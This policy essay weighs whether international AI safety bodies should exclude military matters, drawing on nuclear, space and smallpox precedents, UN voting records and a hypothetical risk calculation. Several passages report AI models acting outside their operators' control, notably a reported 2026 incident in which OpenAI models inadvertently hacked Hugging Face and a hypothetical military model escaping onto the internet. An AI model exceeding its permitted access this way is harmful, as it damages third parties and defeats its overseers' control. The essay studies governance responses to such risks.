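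Sharing a rough result may be enough for some purposes. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its critical threshold, people learned that the model was dangerous without learning how to attack anything. Two governments could agree on a common threshold and tell each other when a model crossed it. This would reveal that they had such a model. A company selling the model would have to disclose that anyway, but an intelligence agency might not want to.

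### Warning of an incident and checking a promise

In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. The incident was both an AI safety failure and a cyber breach. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing would have needed a warning immediately, before anyone could establish whether it was a safety or a security matter.

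A government giving a warning of this kind has to tell the other that a system is out of control, what it is attacking and how to stop it. A rival could use the information to exploit the same flaw elsewhere before others repaired it, and would learn that the developer's model could find it. But the sender could leave out how the model works, who trained it and why it escaped. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments agree on a definition of an AI incident and on who should receive which details. They could do this before an accident, when no one has one to hide.

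The American proposal of September 2026 covered incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out chip export controls. A rule against discussing chips is much easier to apply than one against discussing security, because officials can tell whether someone is asking for chips but cannot always tell whether a runaway program threatens security.

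Checking whether a country is keeping a commitment can reveal more than other forms of cooperation, depending on the method. Suppose two governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one model. Inspectors who visited a data centre would see its chips and security systems, and could pass on what they saw to thieves or saboteurs. If the two countries built a checking device together, one of them might hide a backdoor in the device and use it to fake compliance.

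The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, shows one way to limit such risks. The aircraft carry only approved sensors with a fixed resolution, and the country being observed may inspect the plane before takeoff or supply its own. An equivalent for AI might be a device in a data centre that reports only how much computing power a developer has used. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, mathematical methods that let someone prove a claim about a model without revealing the model.

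Such tools for AI are still at an early stage. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them openly and paying outsiders to look for backdoors. Their low risk rating for verification applies to research on such methods, but an actual inspection could be much riskier. A body that excluded military questions could help design the tools, but it could not send anyone to check a military laboratory. The two governments would need another agreement for that.

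### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are newer methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

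VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports a secret that had lasted for months: the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it and use it to break encryption.

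An incident channel that excluded security would probably not have carried a warning about this discovery. It is unclear whether there was an incident, since no model escaped and nobody attacked anything. The researchers made the discovery while testing what their models could do. A rule that covered only accidents would miss it, however dangerous it was.

The wording of the exclusion also matters. Armed forces and spies rely on cryptography, so a ban on "matters related to military security", like the Arctic Council's, could easily cover the findings. A rule that excluded only security disputes might let them in, because the two governments do not dispute that banks should have sound encryption. The Straits Times reported that Bessent described the dialogue in November as a way to guard against shared risks, which would ordinarily include a weakness in the internet's cryptography.

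Still, a generous rule would have given Washington little reason to warn Beijing. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American communications and also breaks foreign codes. A weakness that other countries do not know about may be useful to it, and a warning would prompt Beijing to replace the affected codes. The value of keeping the weakness secret may therefore have been a bigger obstacle than the agenda.

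If Washington did want to warn Beijing, it could safely say that some current cryptography has a mathematical weakness, that it knows of no immediate threat, and that methods based on different mathematics are unaffected. The companies and US agencies have now made this much public. People can act on the warning without understanding the flaw, because the remedy is to replace the old methods. With ordinary software, by contrast, a repair often shows attackers where the flaw was.

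Naming the algorithm would help defenders decide what to replace first, but it would also show codebreakers where to look. Explaining the attack would let others use it. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding what they call their "methods", but these are ways to break cryptography, so they are part of what the tests found. The companies could describe how they test a model's skill at cryptography without revealing these attacks.

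Even the short warning reveals something useful, since a laboratory that knows a weakness exists has more reason to spend money looking for it. But secrecy may not protect the findings for long. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that Chinese models helped researchers in Finland and China find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese encryption standards. Those standards are experimental, so this is weaker evidence than a flaw in a system already in use. Still, it suggests that Beijing may one day have a similar discovery to report, and Washington would then want a warning in return.

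Vague warnings are easy to misread. On 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Bitcoin plunged that week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts had trouble judging the danger.

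If officials in Beijing received an equally vague message, they might suspect that the Americans could already read their communications. They would also want to know whether the weaknesses affected any of the 119 proposals from which China is choosing its new standards. Washington might be unable to answer without revealing the details it wanted to protect.

Anthropic had published similar findings in July 2026, describing an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The Shanghai AI Laboratory similarly told the designers of three of the experimental Chinese proposals about weaknesses its model had helped find. Researchers in both countries already disclose such flaws when nobody yet depends on the flawed method. An AI safety body could make this practice a rule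 without deciding whether cryptography is a civilian or a military subject.

### What nuclear accidents suggest

Supporters of leaving out security disputes can reply that other fields have handled dual-use knowledge for decades. Airlines and air forces use similar engines, yet countries exchange reports on airliner accidents under a 1944 convention that does not apply to military aircraft. Health ministries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization even though some of the germs could be used as weapons. Nuclear power is a harder case because its fuel and experts overlap with those of weapons programmes.

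When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By September governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States, the Soviet Union and China signed. The convention requires a country to warn others when an accident may send enough radioactive material across a border to matter for their safety. The country must report the time, place and nature of the accident and other facts that help people protect themselves, but it does not have to hand over the reactor's design.

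The negotiators extended this duty beyond civilian accidents. Their list of sources begins with "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which is broad enough to include one in a submarine. They left nuclear weapons off the list but allowed voluntary warnings about them, and all five recognised nuclear powers declared they would give such warnings.

This supports the claim that rivals can agree on limits, though those limits depend mainly on who might be harmed. A similar rule for AI would require a warning whenever a system was acting outside its operator's control and had reached, or might soon reach, the other country's networks. It would apply whether the operator was a company or an army. It would cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face if the victim were Chinese, but not the cryptography findings, because no system had escaped.

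The comparison with nuclear accidents is weaker on enforcement. Fallout is easy to detect, so a government that hides an accident can expect its neighbours to find out. An AI failure may leave no trace abroad, or only traces that look like ordinary hacking. A warning about a software flaw may also help attackers exploit it, a risk that warnings about fallout do not carry.

Governments are less open about military accidents than civilian ones, even when radiation is involved. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test range raised radiation levels in a nearby city. The Russian government said little about the cause, and several of its monitoring stations stopped sending data to the international network used to detect nuclear tests. The release was probably too small to require notice under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, but the episode gives little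 reason to rely on governments to volunteer warnings about military accidents.

Rivals have sometimes shared safety knowledge even about weapons. Bucknall and colleagues cite the American decision in the early 1960s to give the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. A body that excluded military subjects could not have discussed those devices, yet it could accept the full record of a commercial model's hacking test, which would be much more dangerous to share.

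## What exclusion leaves unmanaged

A rule against military subjects would prevent an AI safety body from addressing several of AI's most serious dangers. This does little harm if other forums deal with them. Most of these dangers have another forum, but by the end of 2026 those forums had produced few commitments that the United States, Russia and China all accepted.

### Five dangers outside a civilian mandate

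AI in nuclear command is probably the most serious unmanaged risk, because a software error could convince a president that an attack had begun, even if only a person could order retaliation. Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, warned in October 2026 that AI was creeping into early warning and reconnaissance. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), he said it was hard to tell at what point people would lose control.

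Autonomous weapons find, choose and attack targets without human intervention. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports growing alarm about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A civilian body could study why image-recognition software misidentifies vehicles, but not what an army should do when its drone mistakes a bus for a tank.

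States can also use AI to run cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Civilian experts could measure a model's ability to carry out such attacks, but they could not ask a government to restrain its own hackers.

Theft and sabotage of models are a fourth danger. Someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. Sabotage could be worse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that feared a rival's AI project would try to disable it, first through cyberattacks and perhaps later by striking data centres. The victim might well treat such a strike as the start of a war.

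The last danger is that governments and companies neglect safety to win a military race. Camp and Bachman cite the worry that an AI arms race would lead both to "cut corners". President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security in June 2026 that gives some reason for this worry. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not remove any safety test, but a company that refuses a military use on safety grounds now risks losing a large customer. A civilian body could compare the tests that companies run, but it could not discuss the military pressure to run fewer of them.

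### What the founding texts exclude

The United Nations created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists who assess the evidence each year, and the other is an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue. Their founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the activities of both to "the non‑military domain".

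Governments tightened this wording as they negotiated. An early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. In the next draft, from June, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI, which would have left the scientists some room to look at military uses. By 17 July, the draft limited the two bodies' activities to the non-military domain, and the General Assembly later adopted that limit.

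Despite the limit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, as Tanner and colleagues note. But his speech did not put the subject on the agenda, and governments did not have to respond.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. Members also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. The drafters had little choice about defence because the Council's 1949 statute excludes it. Western governments had founded NATO to handle defence a month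 before the statute.

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to the public and to an army must still follow the Act for its public sales. Developers of the most capable models must also protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A civilian law can therefore reduce the risk of theft without discussing which foreign government might steal the models.

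In the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers justified the military exemption partly by saying that international law was better suited to regulating lethal force. Like the Canadian officials who gave up on a military agenda for the Arctic Council, they were relying on other forums to handle military issues.

The three exclusions also differ on espionage. Both European texts make exceptions for national security, which includes intelligence agencies. The UN resolution excludes only military purposes, so its scientists may study a spy agency's use of AI only if governments don't count the agency as military.

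### The military forums in 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. They had discussed the subject for more than ten years when they met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

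The five-day meeting shows how requiring consensus can weaken a proposal. Løvold, who favours a treaty, traces the changes to the text in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At the start of the week, most governments favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone there seemed to understand, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still had governments negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone.

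The members agreed instead that experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and that governments would decide later whether to make it binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Even a good outcome would cover only part of the military problem, because the convention deals with conventional weapons, not nuclear command.

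The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records three Assembly votes on military AI on 1 December 2025.

| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
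| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States and Russia opposed all three, though they disagree on most other issues in this field. China abstained on autonomous weapons and did not vote against any of the three.

The United States, Britain and France jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the United States repeated the promise with China in 2024. The nuclear resolution went further and demanded human control over whole command and communications systems, so a country could vote against it and still oppose letting machines launch missiles. But the promises cover only the decision to fire, and a faulty warning from elsewhere in those systems could still mislead the president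 who makes it.

The United States supported the general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed it in 2025. In its explanation, quoted by Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, it warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology and American forces under central control. In practice, the resolution led to something much milder, a three-day "informal exchange" between governments and campaigners in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first UN gathering on the subject. That October, 163 states backed a further resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

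Governments also meet outside the UN at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its 20 principles, Dawn reports, although the principles were non-binding and included an affirmation of human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The number of signatories listed in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Foreign Ministry, later reached 45, without the United States, China or Russia. More than 60 countries had endorsed the 2024 summit's document, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. RSIS adds that the A Coruña document was the first from REAIM that neither Washington nor Beijing supported, and that there may not be another summit.

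Some of the hesitation had little to do with AI. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) cites delegates who told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. China's delegation declined to sign but promised closer exchanges with other countries on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

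All five major nuclear powers fund a new UNIDIR centre on AI, peace and security, which planned to open a forum on military AI in October 2026. UNIDIR is a research institute, so it can bring officials together but cannot commit their governments to anything. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do.

A separate UN process covers cyberattacks. Through it, governments have agreed on voluntary norms, such as not damaging one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. These norms apply whether a person or a model does the hacking, but there is no way to enforce them. American and Chinese experts also discuss AI-enabled cyber risks in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which had run for seven years when Brookings published *From Geneva* (2026).

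Rival powers have hardly any forum for addressing theft, sabotage or safety cuts driven by competition. The 2015 deal between Washington and Beijing covered only theft for commercial advantage, so stealing a model for military use would not break it. Bessent reported from Shenzhen that the two presidents have discussed human involvement in military decisions, but such involvement would not stop either side from rushing a model through its tests.

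### Whether civilian bodies cause the gap

A civilian body would not cover military AI, and it might also make military agreements less likely. It could occupy the few diplomats who understand the technology, and it could let governments point to their good work on civilian risks when asked about weapons.

The timing gives little support to this. Talks on autonomous weapons were already moving slowly a decade before the UN created its scientific panel, and the positions that blocked them in November 2026 were long-standing. Security forums also stayed active once the civilian bodies existed. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin find that international efforts on AI and security grew in breadth and depth during 2025, the year the General Assembly founded those bodies.

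The American objection also went well beyond military AI. In 2025, as Bjertén and Varella report, Washington condemned any attempt to decide through the UN how AI should develop, calling it a serious breach of countries' sovereignty. In November 2026 it objected to a draft on the UN's role in non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the European Union also objected and the draft passed by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Adding weapons to the civilian bodies' mandate would hardly have made the United States more willing to use those bodies.

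The exclusion does deprive the military talks of shared evidence. The scientific panel presented its first report in July 2026 and declined to recommend policies, so that nobody could accuse it of taking sides. Experts who start drafting text on autonomous weapons in 2027 could use an equally neutral account of how often such systems misidentify people, but the panel is not allowed to write one. This loss creates no new danger, and governments could make up for it by asking another group of scientists to write the account.

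However, the line between civilian and military matters can itself create a gap. Suppose an army adapts a commercial model for planning supplies, and the model escapes onto the internet. A civilian body might decline to discuss the incident because an army was operating the model, and the weapons talks might decline because the model is not a weapon. Without that line, one of them would have had to deal with it. This is a reason to write the exclusion narrowly, around weapons and operations, so that the civilian body can discuss such an accident even if an army owned the computer.

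### Outer space

Space governance is the closest existing example of a system with two permanent bodies, one civilian and one military. The UN General Assembly set up the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space in 1959, with both superpowers as members. By 1979 governments had used it to negotiate five treaties, including ones on rescuing astronauts and paying for damage from falling satellites.

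The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also decides by consensus, is the main forum for dealing with weapons in space. In 2008 China and Russia proposed to it a treaty against placing weapons in orbit. The United States objected that nobody could verify compliance and that the treaty did not cover missiles fired at satellites from the ground. The Conference has never opened negotiations on the proposal. In December 2025 the General Assembly was still inviting the Conference to set up a working group on a space arms race "as early as possible". The vote was 177 to 2, with the United States and Israel against.

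The civilian committee probably did not cause this deadlock. The Conference has not completed a treaty on any subject since the nuclear test ban of 1996, and it is equally stuck on the production of material for nuclear bombs, which has nothing to do with space. The Conference's consensus rule and the rivalry between its members explain both failures. Handling civilian matters in a separate committee let governments agree on astronauts and satellites without waiting for the Conference.

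The separation has never been complete. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the civilian committee's legal experts helped draft, bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union had already accepted that ban in 1963, so the committee was writing into a treaty a military agreement they had reached elsewhere.

The committee later addressed another military problem through its civilian effects. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris. That year the committee endorsed guidelines under which states should not deliberately destroy spacecraft if the fragments will stay in orbit for long. The guidelines don't limit which weapons a state may own. They are voluntary, and in 2021 Russia blew up a satellite, forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. No one cited here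 has applied this history to AI, but it suggests that a civilian AI body could set rules for damage that spreads to others, whoever caused it, but would struggle to enforce them against armed forces.

### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication is a harsher test, because the Soviet Union, one of the leading partners, was secretly turning the disease into a weapon. Its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, and the country later donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the intensified programme that the World Health Organization (WHO) began in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

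All this time, Soviet military laboratories were growing the smallpox virus. In 1971 smallpox broke out in the port of Aralsk, infecting ten people and killing three. Soviet officials did not report it to the WHO, and a former Soviet general later attributed the outbreak to a weapons test on a nearby island. Ken Alibek, who helped run the weapons programme before he left for the United States in 1992, wrote that the army kept tonnes of the virus ready for use.

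The WHO had no mandate to look for weapons, but a mandate alone might not have helped. States had a military forum for this subject, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons outright. It failed because it has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, and Western governments learned of the programme's scale only when a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

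If the WHO had insisted on settling the weapons question first, millions more people would probably have died of smallpox. But eradicating the disease also made the Soviet weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating and each year more people had no protection. Civilian cooperation on AI could have a similar side effect, since joint research that makes models more reliable also makes them more useful to armies. The parallel is loose, because a government doesn't need a secret stock of AI to benefit from that research.

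### A calculation with invented numbers

Whether excluding security disputes is worthwhile depends on how much of the risk is civilian and how much harder it is to create a body that covers those disputes too. Nobody has measured either, but a hypothetical example shows how they interact.

Suppose AI poses 100 units of risk, 40 civilian and 60 military. A narrow body that excludes military questions has a 50 percent chance of forming and would remove 30 percent of the civilian risk. A broad body that includes them has a 10 percent chance of forming and would remove 30 percent of all the risk. Each body's expected reduction in risk is its chance of forming multiplied by the amount of risk it covers and the share of that risk it would remove.

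| Assumptions | Narrow body saves | Broad body saves |
|---|---:|---:|
| As above | 0.5 × 0.3 × 40 = 6 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3 |
| Broad body's chance is 20 percent | 6 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 |
| Only 20 units of risk are civilian | 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 = 3 | 3 |
| Narrow body removes only 15 percent of civilian risk | 0.5 × 0.15 × 40 = 3 | 3 |

Under the starting estimates, the narrow body comes out ahead even though it ignores most of the danger. It loses its lead if the broad body's chance doubles to 20 percent, or if the civilian share falls by half. Someone who thinks accidental nuclear war is by far the worst thing AI could cause will put the civilian share below 20 units and prefer to attempt the broad body, despite the 90 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

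In the last row, the civilian share stays at 40 but the narrow body does half as much good. This could happen if its members read "military" so broadly that they could not discuss hacking tests or dangerous biology. A badly written exclusion could therefore do as much harm as a much larger military risk.

The governments could also seek a separate military deal. If it removed 30 percent of the military risk, it would cut the total by 18 units, so a 10 percent chance of reaching it gives an expected reduction of 1.8 units. The argument for separate tracks is that this deal and the narrow body together would give an expected reduction of 7.8 units.

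The narrow body might make the military deal less likely, for instance because the two presidents feel they have done enough. Each drop of ten percentage points in the deal's chance would reduce the narrow body's value by 1.8 units. If the chance started at only 10 percent, the narrow body would lose at most 1.8 of the 6 units it saves and would still beat the broad body. But if the chance fell from 40 percent to 10, the loss would be 5.4 units and the narrow body would be worth only 0.6. Its lead over the broad body disappears when the chance falls by about 17 points. This assumes that attempting a broad body would not change the chance of a separate deal, and it ignores the small possibility of getting both.

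A narrow body can therefore do serious damage only to a military deal that was already fairly likely. After the November meeting, a binding UN treaty on autonomous weapons does not look likely. A modest US–China rule for encounters between drones might be, so the two governments would lose more if their civilian talks became an excuse to delay it. Early signs do not suggest such a delay, since they announced the AI dialogue in September together with plans for a military agreement on crisis communications.
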